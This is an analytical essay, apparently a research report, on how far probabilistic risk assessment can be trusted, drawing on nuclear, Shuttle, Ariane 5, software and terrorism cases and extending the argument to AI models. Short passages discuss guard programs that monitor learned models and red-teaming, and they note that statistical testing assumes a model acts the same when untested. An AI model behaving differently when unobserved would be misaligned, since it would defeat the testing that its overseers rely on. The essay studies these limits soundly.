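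The slides don't name the evaluation from the 1980s, and there are several candidates. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of exercises for nuclear plants. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) lists four, on system reliability, common-cause failure, human error and whole accident sequences. Ten teams took part in the exercise on common-cause failure. Their task, described in *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987), was to analyse the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. Rae and colleagues looked at several of the European exercises and report that results commonly differed by more than three orders of magnitude, and sometimes by six. So Leveson's figure for the 1980s is plausible too, at least for the larger disagreements.

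Lauridsen and colleagues mention a 1980s exercise on system reliability in which each team gave an error range around its answer. These ranges were much narrower than the spread between the teams' answers. This may be worse for PRA than any of the ratios above, because its defenders advise reporting a range when knowledge is poor, and a range is misleading if it covers only the uncertainty that one team thought of.

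### Estimating human error

*Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) describes a study of a German reactor in which fifteen teams took part in various phases. One task was to estimate how often staff would make mistakes during routine tests and maintenance. In the first phase, the teams divided up the work so differently that nobody could compare their answers.

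The organisers then narrowed the problem twice. In the final phase, they specified a single mistake (failing to notice that part of a valve hadn't closed), supplied everything except the probability, and told the teams which methods to use. The estimates moved closer together but still differed considerably. Even teams using the same method sometimes took their numbers from different tables, or different rows of the same table.

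More detail didn't necessarily help. Some teams broke the tasks into very small steps, and these analyses tended to miss the most important errors.

Only a comparison with real data can show which team was right. Boring and colleagues describe a study in which Kirwan gave 30 analysts descriptions of 30 tasks, nearly all with error rates already known from real plants or simulators. The analysts were split among three methods, ten to each. About 72 per cent of their estimates fell within a factor of ten of the true rate, and for roughly three-quarters of the analysts, the estimates correlated significantly with the true rates. However, the analysts were poor judges of their own accuracy.

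This is the best evidence for PRA from any of these tests, but it covers only fairly routine work, mostly maintenance. Kirwan left out tasks that required the kind of emergency diagnosis the operator in the cooling example has to make when two pumps have failed and the plant is overheating.

### Meltdowns per reactor-year

Commercial reactors around the world have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Three widely recognised accidents with severe core damage occurred in that time, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only three accidents. If they happened at random at a constant rate, the 95 per cent range is about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

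A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year fits this record well. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is two, and the chance of three or more is about one in three. A frequency of 10⁻⁵ does not fit, because the expected number is then 0.2 and the chance of three or more is about one in 900. The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one in 20,000 is near the bottom of the range.

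The count is open to some argument. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so the accidents damaged five cores. Core damage frequency is a rate per reactor, so the average should be calculated from five, which gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so they are not independent evidence of how often reactors fail, and treating them as independent produces a range that is too narrow. Including the 1966 partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor would raise the number of accidents to four, and a broader definition of core damage would add other early reactors.

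The choice affected a well-known estimate of how often reactors cause major radioactive fallout. In 2012, Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence, of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry, counted four meltdowns, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, in about 14,500 reactor-years. They left out Three Mile Island, which released little radiation. Their count gave one meltdown per 3,600 reactor-years, which they rounded to one per 5,000. At that rate, with some 440 reactors in operation, the world could expect a meltdown every 10 to 20 years.

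In 2014, the economists Escobar Rangel and Lévêque raised a different problem with simple counts. Such counts assume that the accident rate is constant and that the observations are independent, even though engineers change their plants after every major accident. Their model let the rate drift over time and gave recent years more weight. In this model, Fukushima raised the estimated risk of a meltdown in the following year by a factor of ten. A model that tracks changes in safety more closely has less data for each estimate, so a single accident can change the estimate greatly.

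A defender of PRA could also object to the sample. Someone testing the method itself could reasonably exclude Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design and no PRA, and Three Mile Island, which had no PRA of its own in 1979. Excluding Fukushima Daiichi as well would leave PRA with a perfect record, but only by assuming that no plant that melted down had a proper PRA. Analysts had assessed Fukushima, but they had concentrated on failures inside the plant and had not fully analysed tsunamis. It belongs in the sample because leaving out the event that destroys the plant is one of the main ways a PRA can fail.

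US reactors alone are a cleaner sample, but their record does little to settle how accurate the estimates are. US commercial reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years, with one severe accident. The 95 per cent range for their average accident rate is 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ per reactor-year, which covers nearly all of the estimates for individual US plants. A typical estimate would still fall within this range if it were multiplied or divided by five.

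The plants' own estimates have also sometimes disagreed where they should have agreed. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2000), an advocacy group, compared Wolf Creek in Kansas with Callaway in Missouri, two plants designed to be identical. According to the figures reported at the time, some events were 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway than at Wolf Creek. Differences in how the owners ran the plants might explain part of this gap, but the group blamed the NRC for not setting minimum standards for the calculations.

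### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

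The chance of losing two or more Shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million at the managers' estimated failure rate and 39 per cent at the engineers'.

The managers' figure didn't come from a full PRA, so it is poor evidence against the method and better evidence of what happens without it. Feynman also reported a much simpler estimate from a safety officer, who found that about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights had failed. Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be reasonable for a mature design, since engineers find and fix mistakes in a rocket's first flights. This count of roughly similar rockets came far closer to the Shuttle's eventual record than the managers' figure did.

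NASA used PRA much more after Challenger. A 1995 assessment put the risk of losing the vehicle at about 1 in 145 per flight. The final record was 1 in 68, with a 95 per cent range from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes the PRA estimate. This was an easier test than it looks, because the analysts already had dozens of flights and one accident to learn from. Dividing the number of losses by the number of flights up to then would also have given a good estimate.

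As the Shuttle programme was ending, NASA analysts used what they had learned to estimate that the first few flights had each carried a risk of loss of about 1 in 9, roughly ten times the risk at the end of the programme. At 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger without a loss was about 8 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, the estimate relied on knowledge of flaws that had already destroyed two Shuttles, and nobody could have produced it in 1981 without first discovering those flaws.

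### Totals and rankings

Defenders of PRA say that its ranking of the causes of accidents is more trustworthy than its estimate of the total risk. ASSURANCE offers some support. In the first round, four of the six teams that calculated frequencies ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm as the most frequent. After the teams agreed on the facts of the plant, all six did, though their estimates for that accident still differed by a factor of 600. An owner choosing one thing to fix on the basis of frequency would have received the same advice from all six teams.

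The rest of the list was less stable. In the first round, every team ranked a rupture of the truck's tank last or nearly last, and Lauridsen and colleagues stress this agreement. But the team that later raised its estimate for the rupture moved it from last place to fourth out of eleven.

The seventh team, which counted barriers, got almost the opposite result. It ranked an accident at the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, because several safeguards would have to fail first. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the count ignored how strong each safeguard was. This supports Paté-Cornell's argument that leaving out the numbers can make an analysis worse. The other six teams could still have been wrong, since they drew on some of the same failure databases and may have shared the same mistakes.

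An experiment in which the true error rates were known gave a less favourable result. According to Boring and colleagues, Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under twelve sets of conditions, with different workloads and incentives. Their overall error rate was 2.9 per cent. One method predicted 3.7 per cent, and another predicted 1.6 or 2.4, depending on an adjustment. These predictions were quite close, but when judges ranked the twelve conditions by difficulty, their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one. The judges weren't experts, so this is weak evidence about professional analysts, but it shows that predictions of the overall error rate can be accurate even when rankings of the conditions are not.

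The Shuttle is a more encouraging case. Around 1990, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck analysed the tiles that protected it from heat on its return to Earth. They calculated that about 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for roughly 85 per cent of the risk from tile failure, and they warned that insulation could come off during launch and hit the tiles. In 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off and fatally damaged Columbia. Their calculation had not covered this exact accident, because the foam hit a carbon panel on the front of the wing instead of a tile, but an engineer who acted on their warning would have worked on the right problem.

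A good ranking is useful to the extent that it leads to a safer design. Rae and colleagues found no controlled test of whether PRA leads to safer designs than cheaper, non-numerical methods do. The main evidence is engineers' impressions.

### How long a test would take

Rae and colleagues say that the few studies comparing predictions directly with outcomes deal with frequent events in parts of a system. That is why the NRC can check its figures for pumps but not for meltdowns. If accidents happen randomly at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when λT is about 3. An analyst therefore needs about 3/λ years without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ.

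For a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, that means 30,000 reactor-years. For 10⁻⁵, it means 300,000, or nearly 700 years of operation by all the world's reactors. The reactors would also have to stay much the same throughout, or data from the early years would be weak evidence about the later ones.

An AI developer might replace its model every six months. To show that a model causes a serious accident less than once per 10,000 years of use at a typical customer, the developer would need 60,000 customers to use it for the full six months without a serious accident. A popular model could easily have that many customers. But they would all be using copies of the same model, which share the same flaws, just as identical pumps do. Even 60,000 copies would not reveal a flaw that only shows up in circumstances no customer met during those six months.

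The problem is much worse for a global disaster that could happen only once. Showing that its annual probability is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 years, or 6,000 successive models. Pooling the models' records would also require assuming that each new model was no more dangerous than earlier ones, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Minor harms are far easier to measure. A mistake that a model makes once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times in a million, and a developer who checks those conversations carefully enough could have a usable estimate long before the next model comes out.

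## Unlisted accidents, design errors and software

In its first version, the cooling example gave a damage frequency of 10⁻⁹ a year. That is how often the plant would suffer damage if the analysis were right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula that allows for the analysis being wrong:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

X is the accident, and A stands for "the argument is sound". The total risk is therefore the risk if the analysis is sound plus the risk if it is flawed, each weighted by how likely that is. Suppose a report calculates a risk of 10⁻⁹, there is one chance in 1,000 that the calculation rests on a flaw, and the risk in that case is 10⁻³. The total is then

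0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so better data on the pumps would hardly change it.

The second term covers the missing scenarios in Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, as well as flaws such as a wrong theory, an unsuitable model or an arithmetic mistake. Ord and colleagues suggest a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake per simple calculation, given that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases.

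One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a whole argument is flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of medical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and journals retract papers only for serious flaws that somebody notices. Risk assessments have no comparable retraction rate, but the flaws that Rae and colleagues catalogued give no reason to think they are more reliable.

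Allowing for the chance that an analysis is wrong will usually raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹, because nearly every other possible value is higher. A second argument helps if its flaws are unrelated to those of the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both fail one time in a million, and the total drops back to about 2 × 10⁻⁹. This is the same calculation as for the two pumps, and it is wrong for the same reason if both arguments rely on the same failure database.

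The correction matters much less for larger risks. For a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, the same two guesses would add only 1 per cent. Reactors also have an operating record, which limits how bad the flaws can be on average, but there is no such limit for an accident that has never happened. Published estimates of the risk of disaster from AI are also too large for the correction to matter much. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI with the Challenger launch, calls them "very far from tiny". But if a developer calculated that its model had a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of a mistake in the calculation would matter far more than the calculated figure.

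### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Crawford uses it as one of his main examples because the pre-launch estimate of its chance of success was 98.5 per cent, and the inquiry didn't report any component failing to behave as designed.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software, which measured its orientation and movement. The second was ready to take over if the first failed. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), both units had to convert a number related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, but the number was above 32,767, the largest value the 16-bit format could hold. The backup unit registered an error and shut down, as its specification required, and the active unit did the same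 a fraction of a second later. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic code. The main computer treated this code as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket started to break up and destroyed itself.

The software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster. The calculation that failed was meant to align the unit before lift-off and had no use in flight. It kept running after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old, which let Ariane 4 crews restart an interrupted countdown quickly, a feature they had used once, in 1989.

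Engineers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Nobody seems to have checked this reasoning against Ariane 5's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the problem.

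The board also criticised a habit of designing only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and switching to the backup is sensible when the unit breaks at random, but a software mistake is also present in the backup. In the beta-factor model, β was 1, and the computers switched off two "still healthy" units.

The 98.5 per cent figure is weaker evidence against PRA than Crawford suggests. Aviation Week's *Board Faults* describes it as a boast by the European contractors and agencies, and Crawford doesn't say how anyone calculated it. A rocket with a true success rate of 98.5 per cent would fail once in about 67 launches, so a single crash can't refute the figure. Crawford's better point is that this crash was not a matter of chance, since every launch with that software and that trajectory would have ended the same way.

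A fairly ordinary test would have found the fault in Ariane 5, so the accident isn't an example of Perrow's unforeseeable interactions either. It is more like the relief valve with the misleading lights.

There is some dispute about whether the loss of Ariane 5 Flight 501 was a software failure. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* quotes the board's finding of "specification and design errors in the software". Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argues that the real faults were in the engineering of the whole system, including the requirements given to the programmers. The distinction matters when drawing a fault tree, because a branch labelled "software fails to meet its specification" would not have covered software that shut down exactly as specified.

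### Why software has no wear-out rate

A large enough collection of pumps wears out at a fairly steady rate, but software doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and a program in a given state always gives the same answer to the same input. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, write that in this sense software reliability is meaningless, because a program is either correct or incorrect.

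The inputs, however, arrive unpredictably, so the failures can still look random. If a fraction p of inputs trigger a fault and K inputs arrive each hour, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt).

An analyst can talk about a failure rate for software, but the rate describes a program in a particular setting. The same code that had worked well on Ariane 4 was certain to fail on Ariane 5.

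Even in one setting, p may not stay constant. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it was started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. The main problem is that the failures aren't random. If an airline runs the program on 500 aircraft, all 500 copies will fail on the same day, even though a rate of one failure every four years for each copy is well within what a statistician would expect from that record.

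If we set this objection aside and assume that failures do occur at random, testing still runs into the limit described earlier for reactors. After T hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, sets out the resulting requirements, which grow quickly:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Hours without failure | Time with one copy | Time with 10,000 copies |
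|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ an hour | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 30 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁷ an hour | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁹ an hour | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 34 years |

The last row is the relevant one for aircraft, where 10⁻⁹ an hour is a common target for the most dangerous failures. A single failure during the test would mean restarting it.

Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment with one program, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. But if that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last would take hundreds of thousands of years to appear. The method works much better for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day and engineers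 can test it ten times a second, about 16 months would be enough. Flight controls already receive at least ten inputs a second, so testing them at that rate would save no time.

Another idea is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote, much as a plant owner might buy two different kinds of pump. Leveson and Knight tested this in 1986. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Daniels and Tudor report that a later analysis of the same data found that voting among three versions made failures five to nine times rarer. This is a worthwhile improvement, but far smaller than multiplying the failure probabilities would suggest. Voting also doesn't protect against a mistake in the requirements, since every team works from the same ones.

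In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini likewise acknowledged that nobody can confirm such extreme reliability in software. Testing can still support more modest targets. Ladkin's figures imply that 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to show a failure probability below one in 1,000 per demand. He thinks the mathematics suits systems that return to the same starting state each time, such as some reactor shutdown systems. Even then, the test inputs must have the same distribution as the future ones, and the testers must catch every failure. He describes developers who were sure their program didn't depend on satellite positioning at all, but it soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

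### Grading the work instead of the product

Since nobody can measure a rate of 10⁻⁹ directly, the aviation industry grades how carefully people develop the software. The main standard, DO-178C, sets 26 objectives for software at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A, the most critical. The objectives include reviewing the requirements and tracing each piece of code back to them. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels. The highest corresponds to fewer than one dangerous failure per hundred million hours, although Ladkin notes that this rate applies to the whole safety function, including hardware, not just the software.

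Extra rigour does not necessarily justify a lower failure rate. RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, warns in the text that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Daniels and Tudor agree, and consider most of the statistical models for software too optimistic. A PRA analyst therefore has to include the flight software in the fault tree even though the people who certified it decline to supply a failure rate.

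Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a way to get one. They suggest that rigorous development makes people more confident that the software has no serious faults at all. If q is the probability that it has none, and f is the chance that a faulty version fails on any given flight, then the probability of getting through n flights without a failure is

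q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ.

Like the formula for flawed analyses, this one weights the good and bad cases separately. The result never falls below q, however many flights there are. If a fleet will make 100 million flights and engineers are 99 per cent sure that its software is faultless, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the software never fails. If they instead knew that it failed once per billion flights on average, the chance of no failures would be about 90 per cent. Confidence that software is faultless can therefore give more assurance than knowing that its failure rate is tiny, and it is much more plausible that engineers could have that confidence.

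Engineers also need some protection in case the software does have a fault. About a thousand test flights are too few to support a prediction for the lifetime of a fleet. But they can support a prediction for a few aircraft over six months, and the record from those six months can then support one for a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification already works.

The argument is clever, but it depends on an estimate of q. The paper suggests asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a set of objectives would ever fail, or counting the failures of systems already in service, and concedes that both methods have weaknesses. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, takes a middle position. He argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that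 a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce the risk.

The record of aircraft software suggests that the rigour partly works. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify the software against its safety requirements. It attributes the accidents to faults in the requirements themselves or in earlier steps, such as the search for hazards. Its example is the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt properly with the failure of a single sensor. A high value of q for the claim that a program meets its requirements therefore does not imply a high value for the claim that it is safe.

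This bears on the claim that engineers in older industries can specify and bound the ways their systems fail. In one of the most careful of those industries, the software accidents that still happen involve failures that people left off their lists or misjudged. These accidents may be rare, since the last remaining kind of accident will make up 100 per cent of the total however few there are, but incomplete lists of failures are clearly not new with AI.

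### What machine learning adds

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training on data, not from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that fault trees and similar hardware methods were already a poor fit for software, because software fails through its design and not by chance, and that machine learning has "similar and even further limitations". Four things may be new with machine learning.

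Engineers can check an autopilot's code against a written specification of how it should work, but no one can write a specification for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image, which is largely why people train a model to do it. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote in late 2024 that assessors knew too little about how learned models work to verify them in detail, and so had to rely on black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), which deliver "very low confidence".

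This comes closest to a difference in kind between AI and conventional software. Bad requirements are an old problem, as Ariane 5 shows. Checking a program against its requirements is the part that aviation does well, but engineers can't do most of that checking with a learned model. They also lose the main reason to believe that q is high.

The difference looks smaller when AI is compared with people. A pilot has no specification or traceable code either, and airlines deal with this through training, tests, limits on what one pilot may do, and a second pilot. A machine component with this property is new, but some of the same remedies carry over. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "guard", a simple and thoroughly checked program that monitors the learned one and intervenes if it leaves safe limits. This works well where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A guard can detect that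 an aircraft is too low, but detecting that a chatbot's medical advice is dangerous would be much harder.

Khlaaf notes that learned models lack robustness, and that this may be inherent in how developers currently build them. But every program's failure rate depends on its inputs, and Ladkin had already found a conventional case that is almost as hard. The full sequence of inputs to an operating system between start-up and shutdown is probably unique, so the system's past record can't match its future use in the way the statistics require. He called the task "close to infeasible". Long conversations with a language model pose much the same problem. Learned models are worse, though only in degree, because small changes in the input can matter in ways that nobody can trace through the code.

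**Frequent new versions.** Under Daniels and Tudor's rules, a failure-free record applies only to the version that earned it, unless someone can show that the changes don't matter. This was true of software long before machine learning. A popular model has enough users to build up the hours before its replacement arrives, but it is harder to meet Ladkin's condition that testers notice every failure. A pump that doesn't start is obvious, whereas a user may never find out that an answer was wrong. (The test also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.)

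New versions do more to weaken the step-by-step argument of Rushby and colleagues. Six months of safe flights justify flying for another six because the aircraft still run the same software. A developer loses this evidence each time it replaces its model, and without a high q it has little else to rely on. This too is a difference of degree, but a large one, and it makes the missing specification matter more.

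**General-purpose use.** Developers of foundation models, the large models that other companies build products on, don't know where their customers will use them. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this disrupts the earliest steps of safety engineering, such as describing the system's surroundings and looking for hazards there. Khlaaf writes that the risks of general models are "intractable" to evaluate because the models have so many applications and no defined operating conditions.

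Operating systems are general-purpose too, but the US Federal Aviation Administration never certifies software separately. It certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and certifies software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. Khlaaf similarly proposes assessing an AI system within an "operational design domain", a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A hospital that uses a language model to sort incoming patients could then have a list of hazards about as complete as those for other hospital equipment.

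General-purpose use is therefore also a difference of degree, and people can reduce it by assessing narrower uses. This approach fails when users don't stay within the stated conditions. A pump's owner has little reason to use it for anything other than pumping, but someone planning a cyber attack will use whatever model is available, regardless of what its developer designed it for. For that kind of harm, an analyst must again rely on the "other" row, with no failure-free record to limit its size.

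## People and systems that react to being assessed

A warehouse has two entrances, and burglars attack one or the other about once a year. They choose each entrance half the time and get in with probability 0.2, so the owner can expect 0.2 successful break-ins a year, or one every five years. The owner then fits a much stronger door on the east side, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.02. According to the event tree, the expected number of break-ins is now

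0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11 a year,

which is a fall of almost half. But burglars who look at both doors first will all choose the west one, and the owner will still suffer 0.2 break-ins a year. Pumps don't behave like this. Improving one of them doesn't make the other fail more often.

The mistake can also reverse a decision. Suppose the owner could have spent the same money on both doors and cut a burglar's chance of success to 0.15 at each. The single strong door ranks higher in the event tree, because 0.11 is lower than 0.15. Against burglars who look first, the two modest doors are better, with 0.15 break-ins a year instead of 0.2. The ranking is wrong here, although defenders of PRA say that its rankings are more reliable than its totals.

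The owner can still choose with only a rough estimate of how observant the burglars are. If a fraction s of the burglars who would have tried the east door switch to the west, the owner can expect 0.11 + 0.09s break-ins a year with the strong door. The modest doors are better whenever s is above about 0.44.

### Terrorists as random events

According to reviewers, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made much the same mistake in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The assessment covered attacks with 28 biological agents and used an event tree, for which intelligence specialists supplied the probabilities of the terrorists' choices. The reviewers, a committee of the US National Research Council, thought random variables were appropriate for natural disasters, but that the probability of a terrorist choosing a particular attack should be "an output of analysis, not an input". The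 tree also allowed for repeated attacks, even though the first attack would change all the assumptions behind the tree. In 2008, the committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until it had fixed the problems.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS. They argue that analysts can estimate the probability of each attack given the present defences, then revise the estimates whenever the defences change. In the warehouse example, an analyst who knew that the burglars would switch would raise the chance of an attack on the west door from 0.5 to 1 and get the right answer, 0.2. The arithmetic is correct because it follows the rule for dependent failures, using the probability of an attack *given* the new door.

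They also argue that leaving out numbers is dangerous. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the document, meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour, but the State Department took the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the others who had worked on it what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

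Ezell and colleagues concede that it is nearly impossible to find out whether terrorists know about a new defence and have changed their plans in response. Gerald Brown, who had served on the National Research Council's committee, and the risk analyst Tony Cox think this is the main problem. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), they give several small examples in which even an unbiased, well-trained analyst would go wrong.

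In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker gets hold of the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they probably wouldn't work. The attacks ranked most likely therefore never happen. Another attacker might pick whichever attack the experts think is most likely to succeed. Any ranking will then come true, even one produced by a random number generator.

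A government could keep its ranking secret, but attackers can do their own research. Suppose they are choosing between two cities. An attack would succeed with probability 0.3 in city A and 0.6 in city B, and a successful attack on either city would kill a million people if it were undefended. The defender can protect one city heavily, which would cut the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would cut the deaths to 200,000 in whichever city is attacked. A simple PRA predicts an attack on B, so all the protection would go there.

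But suppose the attackers can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. Six times in ten it would, and they attack B. Otherwise they attack A, with a 0.3 chance of success. Protecting only B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting both saves 576,000. The defender's original probabilities were correct, but the attackers acted on information that the defender didn't have.

Past data can mislead a defender for the same reason. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with records of two types of attack:

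| Attackers | Success rate, type A | Success rate, type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers do about twice as well with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the bottom row only because the elite attackers have mostly chosen it. A defender who has only that row will strengthen the defences against type A, and if this pushes the elite attackers towards type B, their attacks will become more successful.

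Brown and Cox also suggest that better information for attackers may reduce the threat, since attackers who learn that a plan would fail will drop it. In their own example, however, research makes a successful attack more likely. Without any research, the attackers are certain to attack B and have a 60 per cent chance of success. If they can research both cities, the chance that they attack at all falls to 72 per cent, but every attack they launch succeeds.

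These examples show that a PRA can mislead a defender, but not how often, because Brown and Cox invented the attackers. They agree that an analyst could model what attackers might learn, for instance with decision trees, but they object to replacing that model with a fixed probability of attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), their reply to a letter from Ezell, they write that whether PRA is useful "depends on how it is done".

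### Treating the attacker as a player

One alternative is to calculate the attacker's choice. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2008 review, describes a model with three stages. The defender first invests in defences, such as one of two anthrax vaccines. The attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack that remains. The defender then limits the damage using what it has bought. A computer searches for the investment that minimises the damage from the attacker's best option. In the warehouse example, that would be the two modest doors.

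The committee also recommends red teaming, in which people play the terrorists and try to win. This is a fairly cheap way to find what the defender has overlooked, but it doesn't show how to divide a budget among different defences.

DHS (2008) rejected many of the committee's criticisms. It said the intelligence specialists had already considered the terrorists' goals and reasoning when giving their probabilities. It also considered the proposed models unrealistic, because they assume that terrorists know which attack would do the most harm. The US government had spent a decade building computer models of such attacks and still couldn't always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need to include what terrorists *think* an attack would do, and there are hardly any data on that.

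This is a fair objection to using the three-stage model as a forecast, but it matters less if the aim is to limit the worst outcome. Attackers who misjudge their options, or who aren't trying to kill as many people as possible, will do less damage than the model predicts. The model therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, but only for the attacks that somebody has listed. A defender who uses it may also spend a lot of money guarding against a plan that no real terrorist could carry out.

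Fifteen years later, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) was more accepting of PRA. It lists PRA alongside game theory as a method for studying both risks, and notes that DHS has used PRA for nuclear terrorism. As DHS pointed out, the results of game theory are only as good as the analyst's knowledge of what the adversaries know, want and have. A newer method, adversarial risk analysis, replaces this knowledge with probability distributions over the opponent's goals and beliefs. It may work for a few well-studied opponents, such as North Korea, but would be hard to use for opportunistic terrorists.

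The 2023 committee also suggests that narrower questions may be more useful to decision-makers than the overall risk of nuclear war. One example is how likely a particular detector at a border crossing is to register a given amount of radiation. An analyst can measure that much as they would a pump's failure rate, because the detector's response doesn't depend on who is smuggling. Predicting which crossing a smuggler will choose still requires a different kind of model.

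### Using up the safety margin

Managers and workers also respond to safety measures, though they aren't usually trying to cause an accident. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), which pictures a workplace as a space with three boundaries: bankruptcy, more work than the staff can cope with, and an accident. Managers move the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff move it away from overload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move it towards an accident, and nobody knows exactly where that boundary is.

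Extra layers of protection can hide this drift. If a plant has four safeguards, people can neglect one for years without any visible effect, because the other three still work. Someone in another department may be neglecting a second safeguard for equally sensible local reasons. Rasmussen thought that the accidents at Bhopal and on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* resulted from steady drift under commercial pressure, not from independent failures that happened to coincide. The failure rates that a PRA estimates may therefore all drift upwards.

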